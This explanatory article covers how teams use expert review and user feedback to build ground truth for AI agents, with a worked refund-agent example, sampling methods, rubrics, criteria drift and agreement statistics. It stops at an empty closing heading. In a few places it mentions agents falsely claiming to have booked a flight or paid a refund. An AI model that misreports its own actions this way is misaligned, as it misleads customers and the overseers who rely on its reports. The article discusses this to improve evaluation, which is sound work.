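# Human feedback loops for AI agents: how expert review and user feedback establish ground truth and validate responses

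## What a human feedback loop for an agent consists of

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, calling tools such as a database or a payment system and often making changes in those systems. In a human feedback loop, people judge what the agent did, and the team running the agent uses their judgements to test and change it. Companies now use agents to answer customers, prepare insurance approvals and diagnose software outages. Most of this work has no existing list of right answers to check the agent against, so the company has to make one, mostly by asking people who know the field.

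A person qualified to judge whether a response is correct in its field is usually called a subject-matter expert. For a clinical summary, the expert is a physician. For a refund, it may be a senior support specialist, who is qualified because they know how the company treats its customers.

### A refund request

Suppose an online shop uses a support agent to handle refunds. The agent can look up orders, read the returns policy, issue refunds of up to $100 and pass larger ones to a person. The policy lets customers return unwanted goods within 30 days of delivery and faulty goods within 12 months. A customer writes that a pair of $80 headphones, delivered 38 days ago, no longer charges. The agent finds the order, opens the policy and replies politely that no refund is possible because the 30-day return period has passed.

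The reply is wrong because the agent applied the rule for unwanted goods to a faulty item. A reviewer who saw only the reply could easily miss this, so the reviewer also needs the trace, which is the full record of one agent run: the messages, tool calls, retrieved documents and final response. In the trace, the reviewer can see that the agent retrieved the right policy page but picked the wrong paragraph. This needs a different fix than a failure to find the page.

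Even a trace can mislead a reviewer who reads only the agent's own words. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, separates the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the outside world when the run ends. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

### Why there is no answer key

Some tests of agents come with an answer key. The retail tasks in *τ-bench* (2024), a public benchmark, pair the agent with a second language model that plays the customer. Its designers wrote each customer's identity, intent and preferences so that the shop's policy allows only one outcome, and they recorded the database changes that outcome requires. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with this record.

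Real customers may accept more than one outcome. The owner of the headphones might accept a refund, a replacement or store credit, and an agent could properly offer any of these in many different wordings. Anthropic makes the same point about conversational agents in general and describes a case in which a written answer key failed. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy while working on a flight-booking problem from the successor to *τ-bench*. The run failed the test, although its solution served the user better than the expected one.

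Correctness also depends on rules that hold only inside one organisation. An answer of twelve months for faulty goods is right at this shop but may be wrong at another. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with teams that run agents for real users. One team, a provider of automated communication services, could not use a standard benchmark because each client had its own tools and localised dialogue. A general customer service test would not have contained the right answers for each client.

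Feedback can also be delayed. Pan and colleagues note that coding agents are a rare case in which output can be checked quickly, by compiling the code and running its tests. Feedback on an agent that handles insurance claims arrives much later, as a financial loss or a patient's delayed approval.

A Canadian refund dispute shows how errors are harder to catch when the right answer depends on a company's own policy and feedback comes late. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares on November 11, 2022. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy page ruled out claims after travel. Nothing in the conversation would have exposed the mistake, because the rule was plausible and Moffatt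 believed it and bought the tickets. A reviewer with the policy page open could have caught it in a minute. Instead, an Air Canada representative conceded three months later that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars in February 2024, fifteen months after the reply. The airline did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model, but its answer would be equally hard to check either way.

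Without an answer key, a team builds its own ground truth, which is the set of verdicts or reference answers it agrees to treat as correct when it measures the agent. This ground truth can be wrong if people misread their own policy, and it goes out of date when the policy changes. Anthropic's working test for a good task is that two domain experts, judging separately, would reach the same verdict on whether a response passes. If they would disagree, the team's rules leave a question open that measuring the agent can't settle.

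### Feedback and expectations

In ordinary speech, "feedback" means anything a reviewer offers. MLflow, an open-source platform that many teams use to record and test AI applications, makes an important distinction between two kinds.

MLflow's *Feedback Concepts* uses "feedback" in a narrow sense, to mean an assessment of what the agent actually produced. It has the name of the quality being assessed, a value such as pass or fail, and a rationale. In the headphones example, the name might be "policy correctness", the value "fail", and the rationale "applied the unwanted-goods rule to a faulty item". Feedback can come from a person, a piece of code, or an automated judge, which is a language model that labels responses in place of a reviewer.

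An expectation describes what the agent should have produced. MLflow's *Expectation Concepts* treats expectations as ground truth and allows only humans as their source. For the headphones, the specialist might write that the agent should recognise a claim for faulty goods, confirm the order, and offer a refund of $80 or a replacement. An expectation can allow many acceptable wordings. For example, a customer-service expectation in MLflow's *Ground Truth Expectations* specifies only whether the agent should escalate, which elements the reply must contain, its maximum length and its tone.

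When the team changes the agent, the next version will write a different reply, so a "fail" given to the old reply does not carry over to the new one. The expectation still applies because it is attached to the customer's request, and it can be used to check any later version's reply to that request.

Databricks' *Collect feedback and build datasets*, the documentation for the company's hosted MLflow, describes three steps for turning a trace into a test case: open the trace, record the correct answer on it as an expectation, and add the trace with its expectation to an evaluation dataset. The team can then give every new version the same request and compare the result with the specialist's answer. In the refund example, code can check whether the payment system shows $80, but a person or an automated judge has to read the message.

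The test must also preserve the circumstances of the stored request. The headphones must still be 38 days past delivery whenever the test runs, because after a year the refusal would be the right answer. Anthropic recommends starting each trial from a clean environment, mainly so that leftovers from one run cannot affect the next. For an agent that reads live order records, this means storing a copy of the order and fixing the date. It also helps to record which version of the policy the specialist relied on, so that reviewers can find the expectations to recheck when the policy changes.

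### Two meanings of "before release"

When a company reports that people check its agent's work before release, it can mean either of two quite different things.

In a human feedback loop, people may approve a new version of the agent before it goes into service. The team runs the version on stored requests, with no customer waiting, and compares the results with the experts' expectations. Because the team is judging an error rate, even a properly approved version will still make mistakes. If it handles 1,000 refund conversations a day and gets 95% right, customers will receive about 50 wrong replies daily.

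It may also mean that a person approves a single response. The agent drafts the reply about the headphones, and a support specialist reads it and sends, edits or rejects it. This can stop the particular error before it reaches the customer, but the specialist has to spend time on each message and the customer has to wait. It does little to show whether this month's version is better than last month's, unless somebody records and counts the specialist's decisions.

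Pan and colleagues found both kinds of approval in use. Some teams work with domain experts during development to build test sets and validate responses. In production, one team's agent recommends steps for keeping software services running, and engineers decide whether to carry them out. A company can easily have one kind without the other, so saying that "experts review the agent's answers" doesn't make clear which kind it has.

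### Once round the loop

The system stores a trace of each agent run, and the team picks some for review, since experts cannot read them all. Experts label those responses and record what they expected the agent to do, and the team settles their disagreements. The results go into a reference set, a versioned collection of requests with expert labels or reference answers. To save expert time, the team often adds an automated judge and checks its verdicts against the experts' before relying on it. A new version of the agent then has to pass a release gate, the set of checks between development and users. For some kinds of response, an expert also approves each message before it goes out. After release, customers' ratings, corrections and behaviour reveal problems that the reference set did not contain. The team uses the reviewed failures to change the agent's instructions, tools, documents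 or underlying model, then reviews traces from the changed agent in the same way.

Few teams run all of this. Pan and colleagues describe a shorter form that teams used in fields as different as human resources, infrastructure and data analysis. The team starts with a small set of trusted questions and answers, collects real user interactions, and expands the set through expert review.

### How common the practice is

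The most detailed figures come from the same work by Pan and colleagues, first posted in December 2025. They conducted 20 case studies through interviews between April and November 2025, 14 on agents in full production and six on pilots with real users. They also ran an online survey of people who build agents, which drew 306 valid responses. The published results are based on the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, and only 31 people answered the one on evaluation methods, which was in a second part that respondents could decline.

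| Finding | Share | Number behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses human verification | 74% | 23 of 31 survey answers |
| Uses an automated judge | 52% | 16 of 31 survey answers |
| Uses both | 39% | 12 of 31 survey answers |
| Uses rule-based checks | 42% | 13 of 31 survey answers |
| Evaluates without a benchmark set | 75% | 15 of 20 case studies |

The 74% is a loose estimate because it is based on only 31 answers. If the respondents had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 57% to 86%. The sample was not random, because Pan and colleagues recruited through agent-building events, an online course and their professional networks. They warn against reading the results as fixed prevalence rates.

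According to the paper's abstract, 74% of teams depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but the survey asked people to tick every method in use, so the answers don't show which method each team relied on most. The human evaluation category also included manual checks of citations, crowdsourced ratings and red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail, as well as expert review. The share of teams with subject-matter experts reviewing responses could therefore be well below 74%.

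The 75% figure is firmer but comes from a smaller group. Pan and colleagues use "benchmark set" to mean a curated collection of tasks with expected outputs, which is close to what this loop is supposed to produce. Fifteen of the 20 teams had none and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Of the five teams that had built one, four assembled it from existing material such as logs and support tickets, and one started from scratch with expert labels. Human checking is common among the 20 teams, but turning the checks into a reusable answer key is much less common.

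Other surveys found similar results. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, with 1,340 responses from late 2025, put the use of human review at 59.8% and automated judges at 53.3%. LangChain sells tools for this work, and its respondents came largely from technology companies. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners building products on language models, not all of which were agents. Fifteen used expert evaluation, 17 collected user feedback and 13 ran automated tests. Much of the human checking in such figures is informal. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,048 people in the field, in which the most common evaluation method was still the "vibe" review, where somebody tries the system and forms an impression.

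Yaron also found that, among respondents building with agents, the share whose agents can change data in other systems rose from 52% to 89% in a year. A refund agent with this ability can make a wrong payment as well as give a wrong answer. Companies may have become warier of leaving such actions to automated checks. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported that 56% of organisations with autonomous agents let some code or system changes go live on automated evaluation alone, or planned to within a year. The figure had been 75% a month earlier, though such a large drop in one month may be partly due to differences in who responded.

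## Choosing which responses experts review

If a refund agent handles 1,000 conversations a day and a support specialist needs five minutes to read each trace, reading one day's traces would take more than 80 hours. Experts can therefore read only a sample, and how the team chooses it determines what they can learn.

### Finding failures and estimating their rate

A team may want examples of failures to work out what to fix, and it may also want to know what share of all conversations goes wrong. A sample packed with failures is useful for deciding what to fix, but it can badly mislead a team that uses it to estimate how often conversations go wrong.

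Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, drew three samples of 100 traces from public runs of *τ-bench*, the benchmark with simulated customers. They picked one sample at random and limited another to conversations with at least ten user messages. They chose the third using behavioural signals that a program can detect with little computation, such as a customer rephrasing a request or the agent repeating a tool call. Three annotators, who did not know which sample a trace came from, judged whether it would give a developer a plausible idea for improving the agent. They said yes to 54% of the random traces, 74% of the long ones and 82% of those picked by signals. The difference between the last two could easily be chance, but both methods did clearly better than random sampling.

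According to the benchmark's answer key, the agent failed in 37% of the random traces, 70% of the long ones and 52% of those picked by signals, though all three samples came from the same pool. A team that measured its agent's failure rate on the long conversations would have got a figure almost twice as high as the random sample's.

### What each method finds and misses

Random sampling gives every conversation the same chance of review. It doesn't require knowing in advance what failures look like, and the failure rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the rate in all traffic. However, it can miss rare faults. A fault that affects one conversation in 100 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 100. Experts also spend much of their time on uninformative traces. In the retail half of the *Signals* study, 35% of randomly chosen traces were informative, compared with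 78% of those chosen using signals.

In stratified sampling, the team divides responses into groups, such as by product line or refund size, and draws at random from each. This guarantees that experts review some responses from small but important groups, as long as the team thought to define those groups.

In clustering, software groups traces with similar content so that experts can read a few from each cluster. This can reveal a kind of request that nobody expected. Husain and Shankar warn in *AI Evals*, a guide drawn from their course for engineers and product managers, that the result depends on which features the software compares. The trace with the wrongly refused headphones might well end up in a large cluster of correct refusals because the wording is nearly the same.

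A classifier, such as an automated judge or a set of rules, can flag likely failures for review. Experts then see many failures per hour, but mostly of kinds the classifier can already recognise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their signals will miss traces that are fluent, unremarkable and factually wrong. The headphones refusal fits that description because the agent was polite, found the right page and repeated nothing.

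Sampling from complaints and negative ratings finds failures that people cared enough to report. It misses errors that users don't notice at the time, such as the false refund rule that Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt.

Husain and Shankar advise including some random traces in every batch, whatever other selection methods the team uses. Only random traces can reveal failures that no existing flag, cluster or complaint points to.

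### Estimating the rate from an uneven sample

A team can get an unbiased estimate of the failure rate from a sample that favours likely failures, as long as it knows how much the sample favours them. Suppose an automated judge has flagged 1,000 of 10,000 refund conversations. Experts read 100 random conversations from the flagged group and 100 from the rest.

| Group | Conversations | Read | Failures found | Failure rate | Estimated failures in group |
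|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 400 |
| Unflagged | 9,000 | 100 | 3 | 3% | 270 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 43 | | 670 |

Pooling the two samples gives 43 failures in 200, or 21.5%. This is far too high because experts read one in ten of the flagged conversations but only one in 90 of the others, so a failure in the flagged sample represents ten conversations and a failure in the unflagged sample represents 90.

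The stratified estimate corrects for this by multiplying each group's failure rate, p, by its share of the traffic, W, and adding the results:

estimated rate = Σ W × p = (0.1 × 0.40) + (0.9 × 0.03) = 0.067, or 6.7%

The standard error, with n for the number of conversations read in each group, is:

standard error = √( Σ W² × p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.1² × 0.24/100 + 0.9² × 0.0291/100 ) ≈ 0.016

That is 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 3 points either way. The formula leaves out a small correction for having read a tenth of the flagged group. About nine-tenths of the variance comes from the unflagged group, where the estimate is based on three failures. An exact binomial calculation shows that three failures are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, or about 60 to 770 failures among the 9,000 conversations.

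The judge did not flag about 40% of the estimated failures (270 of 670), so a team that sent only flagged conversations to its experts would miss them.

The estimate can be valid even if the judge is inaccurate. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's answers by its stated confidence, which was often wrong. The estimate was still right on average, because that requires only random draws within each group and the correct weights. A poor grouping makes the estimate less precise, since groups with similar failure rates give little advantage over a plain random sample.

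How labels are divided between groups also affects the error. In simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, Choi and colleagues found a typical error of 4.56 points when they split 200 labels equally between groups, and 2.46 points when they split them according to each group's share of the answers. The model had expressed similar confidence in most answers, so an equal split gave small groups more labels than they needed. In the refund example, the two splits perform about equally well because the small flagged group also has the most mixed results.

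The division that gives the most precise estimate, called Neyman allocation, assigns each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. For the refunds, this means roughly 48 flagged and 152 unflagged conversations, which would cut the margin from 3.2 points to 2.8. A team can't know those standard deviations before the review, so Choi and colleagues suggest labelling about ten cases from each group first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

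A random sample of 200 conversations would have contained only about 13 failures, with a margin of error of 3.5 points on the failure rate. The equal split produced 43 failures and a slightly tighter estimate, so one review can both find failures and estimate how often they occur. The team needs to record which group each reviewed conversation came from and how many conversations that group contained, because both are required to calculate the weights later.

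### Letting earlier labels guide the next choice

Active learning uses the labels experts have already given to help choose what they read next. Husain and Shankar describe a version in which a coding agent clusters the traces and offers examples from each cluster. As experts add labels, the agent updates a list of failure types and looks for similar cases or different failures. For example, once a specialist has marked the headphones refusal as wrong, the coding agent could search for other refusals after day 30 in which the customer mentions a defect.

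A related method, active testing, uses the same idea to estimate an error rate. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) gave a second model a few labelled examples, used it to predict which cases the model under test was likely to do badly on, and sampled those cases more often. A plain average of such a sample is biased, so they weighted each result to correct for its chance of selection. On tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive, this typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. Agent traces are much longer and harder to label than film reviews, so the reduction may not hold for them.

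Active testing also depends on accurate labels. It worked poorly for one pairing of models on the film reviews, and Berrada and colleagues traced the problem to mislabeled reviews. Of the 45 reviews on which the tested model appeared to do worst, 75% had the wrong label. The method's performance recovered once they removed the suspect cases.

Many teams have an automated judge that can score every response cheaply. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) worked out which responses should also go to a more expensive rater, such as an expert. They start with the judge's average score and correct it using the differences between the judge's and expert's scores on responses both have rated, dividing each difference by that response's chance of being selected for expert review. That chance should be higher where the judge is more likely to be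 wrong, and the expert should review every response above some level of doubt.

Every case must have some chance of expert review, even when the judge seems certain. If experts never read unflagged refunds, no weighting can account for the 270 failures among them. The method also helps little when the judge is about equally reliable everywhere, and when the judge is bad enough, the best policy is to send every case to the expert. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) likewise found that varying the rate of human review saves the most when a judge predicts human ratings well in some areas and poorly in others.

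### User ratings first, experts second

*Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage design that Capital One uses for an assistant that helps its support staff find answers in the bank's internal documents. Staff rate answers with a thumbs up or down as they work, producing thousands of interactions a day. The bank then draws a sample of these, stratified by product type and line of business, and collects details of each case, including the question, the answer and the retrieved text.

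Subject-matter experts review the cases offline. They check whether each answer is complete, correct and supported by the retrieved text, and they may rewrite it into an ideal answer. The bank uses the results to train and test a model that predicts whether an answer is correct.

The sample includes answers that staff liked as well as those they disliked, so experts can catch an answer that looked helpful to a busy employee but left out a required step. A sample of only thumbs-down answers would miss these errors.

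The design leaves out answers that nobody rated. To estimate the failure rate across all traffic, a team copying it would need to add unrated answers as another group and weight each group by its share of traffic. Huang and colleagues withheld details of the dataset for confidentiality, so they describe how the process works but don't report how often experts disagreed with the staff's ratings.

### Synthetic cases before launch

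Before launch there is no traffic to sample, so teams often ask a language model to write test requests. Husain and Shankar recommend first listing the ways requests vary. For refunds, these might be the item's condition, the time since delivery and the customer's mood. The team writes about 20 combinations by hand, has a model produce more, and uses a separate prompt to turn each combination into a message. This avoids the repetitive requests a model tends to write when simply asked for test questions. The team can also test rare cases on purpose, such as a faulty item returned on the last day of the twelfth month.

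A team cannot use synthetic requests to estimate how common a failure will be, because the team or its model chose the mix of requests. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compares 1,851 synthetic questions for a university chatbot in Warsaw with 322 that students said they had recently needed answered. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words, against 15.7 for the synthetic ones, and a quarter of those with a known source page concerned the academic calendar. About half of the students' questions had no single page that could answer them, often because they needed live or personal information. The synthetic questions all came from existing documents, so they did not test whether the chatbot would decline to answer or refer a student elsewhere.

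For questions that had a source page, the search system put the right page in its top five results 82% to 90% of the time on synthetic questions, but only 53% to 55% of the time on students' real questions. The search method that scored best on the synthetic questions took eight times as long as the fastest one and did no better on the students' questions.

Synthetic requests can also make the job look harder than it is. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) found in *The Coverage Illusion* that, judging by synthetic queries, over 90% of searches at the Danish National Encyclopedia needed extra processing by a language model, compared with 27.8% of real users' queries. Because the error can go in either direction, a team can't correct for it by lowering its synthetic scores by a fixed amount.

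Evaluating an agent takes a whole conversation, so a second model usually has to play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and pushed back less when things went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), changing only the model that played the customer shifted an agent's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points.

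*Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* (Yan, 2025) finds that synthetic failures, where a model writes deliberately bad responses, are either too exaggerated or too subtle. Yan prefers to collect the mistakes that a weaker model makes when asked for good responses.

### How much to review, and how often

Husain and Shankar give the most specific advice on how many traces to review, though they offer it as opinion from practice and no experiment has established their numbers. They suggest starting with a varied pool of about 100 traces and reading at least the first 30 without help from a model, because its early suggestions could bias the reviewer. After that, software can propose likely failures for the reviewer to accept or reject. The reviewer continues until new traces stop revealing new kinds of failure.

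They recommend repeating this with at least 100 new traces per cycle, and the cycles they have seen typically last two to four weeks. Between cycles, a team might read 10 to 20 traces a week, focusing on unusual ones such as very long conversations. A team needs another full review after an incident, a surge in complaints or a significant change to the agent, while a stable system may need one only monthly.

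These sample sizes are suitable for finding failures. A random sample of 30 traces would miss a fault affecting 3% of conversations about 40% of the time, and a sample of 100 would miss it about 5% of the time. But they are small for measuring a failure rate. If the true rate is 5%, a random sample of 100 gives a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points, and halving that margin takes four times as many traces. The weekly batch can't be used to estimate the rate because its traces are chosen for being unusual.

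Testing an automated judge requires even more failures. Yan recommends 50 to 100 among at least 200 labelled responses. At the refund agent's estimated failure rate of 6.7%, experts would have to read about 750 to 1,500 random conversations to find that many, but only about 125 flagged conversations to find 50. The judge would already have caught all 50, so the team would still need unflagged conversations to learn which failures the judge misses.

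## How experts write ground truth and settle disagreements

A support specialist has to turn the trace of the refused headphones into an entry in the team's reference set, but another equally qualified specialist might have written a different entry.

### From a trace to an entry in the reference set

The specialist starts with a plain, free-form note, such as "Customer says the headphones no longer charge. Agent treated this as a change of mind and refused under the 30-day rule." Husain and Shankar, in *AI Evals*, advise reviewers to note the first thing that went wrong, since early errors often cause later ones. Reviewers should also record problems the model didn't cause. For example, an agent may approve a return but have no way to send a shipping label, which leaves the customer stuck. The team can look for causes after it has decided which problems to fix.

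After reviewing a few dozen traces, the specialist groups similar notes into failure types and counts them. A language model can propose the groups once there are 30 to 50 notes, but it may merge problems that need different fixes. In Husain and Shankar's example, a model puts "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" under one heading. At the shop, a group called "wrong refusals" could include both the headphones case, where the agent chose the wrong rule, and the case of a coat returned on day 29, where the agent miscounted the days.

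The specialist then gives the reply a verdict, writes a short reason and records what the agent should have done. The finished entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the headphones |
|---|---|
| Request | Customer's message, copy of the order, date fixed at day 38 |
| Verdict on the recorded reply | Fail |
| Failure type | Unwanted-goods rule applied to a faulty item |
| Reason | Customer reported a charging fault, so the 12-month rule applies |
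| Expected result | Refund of $80 or a replacement |
| Policy | Returns policy version 6, paragraph on faulty goods |
| Labelled by | Senior support specialist |
| Added in | Reference set version 14 |

A reviewer in a hurry may leave out the reason for a judgment. A colleague who disagrees then can't tell whether the reviewer misread the policy or the conversation.

The set also needs requests that the agent should refuse. If it contained only claims for faulty goods that had been wrongly refused, an agent that refunded everybody would get full marks. Anthropic had a similar problem when it built tests for web search in its Claude app. It had to include questions that the model should answer from memory as well as questions that called for a search, because testing only the second kind would have rewarded a model that searched for almost everything.

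### Pass or fail, or a score from 1 to 5

Husain and Shankar recommend marking each reply pass or fail rather than scoring it from 1 to 5, which many teams prefer because a score seems to hold more information. They argue that reviewers using a scale disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions, and work more slowly. They also say that a scale needs larger samples to detect a change. That is doubtful as a general rule, since reducing a reliable score to pass or fail normally discards information. The claim would hold only if the scores were very noisy.

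Research hasn't settled whether experts should use pass/fail labels or finer scales. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students' average scores agreed best with the models' on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. This suggests that the choice of scale matters, but Li and colleagues did not test pass/fail labels. They also cite older studies of human ratings in which finer scales produced more consistent results than coarse or binary ones.

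A more convincing reason to use pass/fail labels is that someone eventually has to decide whether a reply was acceptable. If the refund specialist gives it a 3, that decision is put off and often falls to an engineer who knows less about refunds.

Pass/fail labels can still record partial success if the specialist splits the task into several checks. Anthropic recommends partial credit because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. However, averaging the checks can give a bad reply a high score. The headphones refusal was polite, cited a real policy and concerned the right order, so it might pass three of four checks while denying the customer a refund. Husain and Shankar therefore suggest reporting the share of responses that pass every check, alongside the results for each check.

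### Reference answers and rubrics

A reference answer, which is an example of a correct response, works well when there is one right result, such as a refund of $80. But a grader can reject correct responses if it compares them to the reference more strictly than the task requires. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher found, among other errors, that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the team fixed the errors and ran the model in a less restrictive setup.

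A rubric lists criteria for judging a response and leaves the agent free to meet them in its own way. An expert's answer can still be a useful starting point for writing the criteria. For *MedRealMM* (2026), a test built from Chinese online medical consultations, a language model drafted criteria from each physician's original reply. Other physicians then corrected the draft over several rounds, removing criteria that only described how the first physician had answered.

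The best-known large example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how it was built in *ClinConsensus*, where they compare it with their own medical test. A group of 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, most of them generated by language models. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, positive or negative, and a response's score is the normalised sum of the points for the criteria it meets.

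Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many. The physicians wrote criteria that describe what any good reply would contain, so researchers can reuse them on systems built later. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above search results, against 41,180 HealthBench criteria. About 30% of those criteria described content to avoid.

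Negative points matter when an agent can falsely claim to have done something. Suppose the refund rubric gives 5 points for recognising the fault, 5 for offering a refund or replacement and 2 for explaining the next step, but deducts 8 if the agent says it has paid the refund when the payment system shows no payment. A reply that earns all the positive points but makes this false claim scores 4 out of 12, instead of the 12 it would score without the penalty.

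Someone had to decide to deduct 8 points, not 3, for a false claim of payment. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical test, criticises HealthBench for having physicians choose and weight the criteria by hand, with no stated rationale for the priorities and no formal link to medical evidence. GAPS derives its criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. A shop can get part of the benefit by noting which policy paragraph each criterion comes from.

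*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a test of agents that write research reports, also uses criteria weighted by hand, but it separates mandatory criteria from optional ones. A response must satisfy the mandatory criteria to be adequate. Under that scheme, a good explanation couldn't make up for a wrong decision in a refund reply.

Rubrics of this quality take many hours of work. Sharma and colleagues report more than 2,800 hours of human labour for 101 prompts, about 28 hours each. For *ClinConsensus*, physicians spent 8 to 16 hours writing each case and its 30 criteria.

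Even a carefully written rubric can ask for more than a competent expert would provide. Zheng and colleagues asked hospital physicians to answer 285 of their cases, and a separate group of physicians marked the answers. On average, the answers met only 34% of the criteria, about 10 out of 30. Most of the physicians in the pool were residents, and the team had already removed cases that were easy for language models, so this is probably a low estimate of how well experts would score. Still, a score of 34% on such a rubric doesn't mean that two-thirds of the answer was wrong. A team can check its own rubric by having a specialist answer a few requests and marking those answers before the agent's.

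### Criteria drift

Experts often change their standards as they read outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*, after watching nine practitioners use a tool for building automated checks. In the default task, a language model picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. The practitioners could either choose criteria first or start by grading outputs with a thumbs up or down.

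Some participants added criteria when they met a kind of error they had not thought of, and others reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided that most of the entries being proper nouns was enough. Another noticed that the model sometimes turned the hashtag "#Nike" into "Nike" and had to work out whether that broke the rule against hashtags. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Several changed earlier grades. One twice failed an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with previous grades.

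The study was small and short, and its participants were developers judging an unfamiliar task, so the criteria of a specialist who has handled refunds for ten years may well drift less. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would end the drift, though they did not test this. They compare it to courts, where new cases keep raising questions the existing rules did not anticipate, and to teachers who revise a marking scheme after seeing what students wrote.

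Drift can improve a standard or erode it. The hashtag question exposed a gap in the rule. But the proper-noun criterion became looser because the model kept breaking it, which should worry a team that plans to use the labels to evaluate the model. Similarly, a specialist who has read forty polite refusals could start to accept "please contact the manufacturer" as a reasonable answer to a customer with faulty headphones.

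Practitioners disagree about what to do. Anthropic advises teams to define success early, and even to write tests for abilities the agent does not yet have. Two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how the agent should handle an unusual case, and they have to choose when they write the test. A team that waits may end up deriving its success criteria from what the live system already does.

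Husain and Shankar think that a detailed rubric written in advance can make reviewers concentrate on its items and overlook everything else. Their example is also a refund agent. It follows the policy by passing certain refunds to a person, but only someone who reads the conversations will notice that customers find the process frustrating. Husain and Shankar generally advise against writing tests before building a feature, because they think a team can't predict how a language model will fail.

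The two sides are closer in practice. Anthropic tells teams to begin with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures and to read transcripts regularly. Husain and Shankar accept early tests for definite constraints, such as never mentioning a competitor. Neither side offers an experiment comparing the two orders of work.

For most agents the answer probably depends on where the criterion comes from. The shop settled the 12-month rule before the agent existed, so the specialist can write that check on the first day and shouldn't loosen it after reading examples. Nobody can say in advance what makes a handover to a person frustrating, so the specialist should read examples before writing those criteria. When a criterion changes, the specialist has to recheck the earlier labels that depended on it, or the reference set will contain labels that apply two different standards for the same criterion.

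### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

To find out how far a label depends on who wrote it, two experts label the same responses without seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose they do this for 100 refund replies:

| | Second expert passes | Second expert fails |
|---|---|---|
| First expert passes | 70 | 10 |
| First expert fails | 10 | 10 |

The two experts agree on 80 of the 100 replies. But each expert passes 80% of replies, so some of that agreement could be chance. If they assigned verdicts at random at that rate, they would both pass a reply 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so they would agree 68% of the time.

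Cohen's kappa, written κ, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the experts achieved. With observed agreement p₀ and chance agreement pₑ:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On a widely used scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", higher ones are "almost perfect", and 0.375 is only "fair". In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two people marking answers to Brazilian university entrance exams against pass/fail criteria agreed 94.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82.

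In the refund result, when one expert fails a reply, the other fails it only half the time. For a team that wants to find and fix failures, this is a more serious problem than "80% agreement" suggests. The estimate is also rough because it is based on only 100 replies, and its 95% confidence interval is about 0.15 to 0.60.

Kappa depends heavily on how common failures are. If the experts had both passed 40 replies, both failed 40 and split on the other 20 as before, they would still agree on 80%, but kappa would be 0.6 instead of 0.375. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that summarise clinical evidence, therefore reports a second statistic, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and falls less when most replies pass. For the table above, AC1 is about 0.71. Because the two statistics can differ this much on the same labels, it is safer to publish the four counts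 along with any coefficient.

Physicians agree with each other about as well as the two refund experts do. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether responses met the consensus criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases and marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. A rough calculation from these figures gives a kappa of about 0.36.

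### What expert disagreement does to a score

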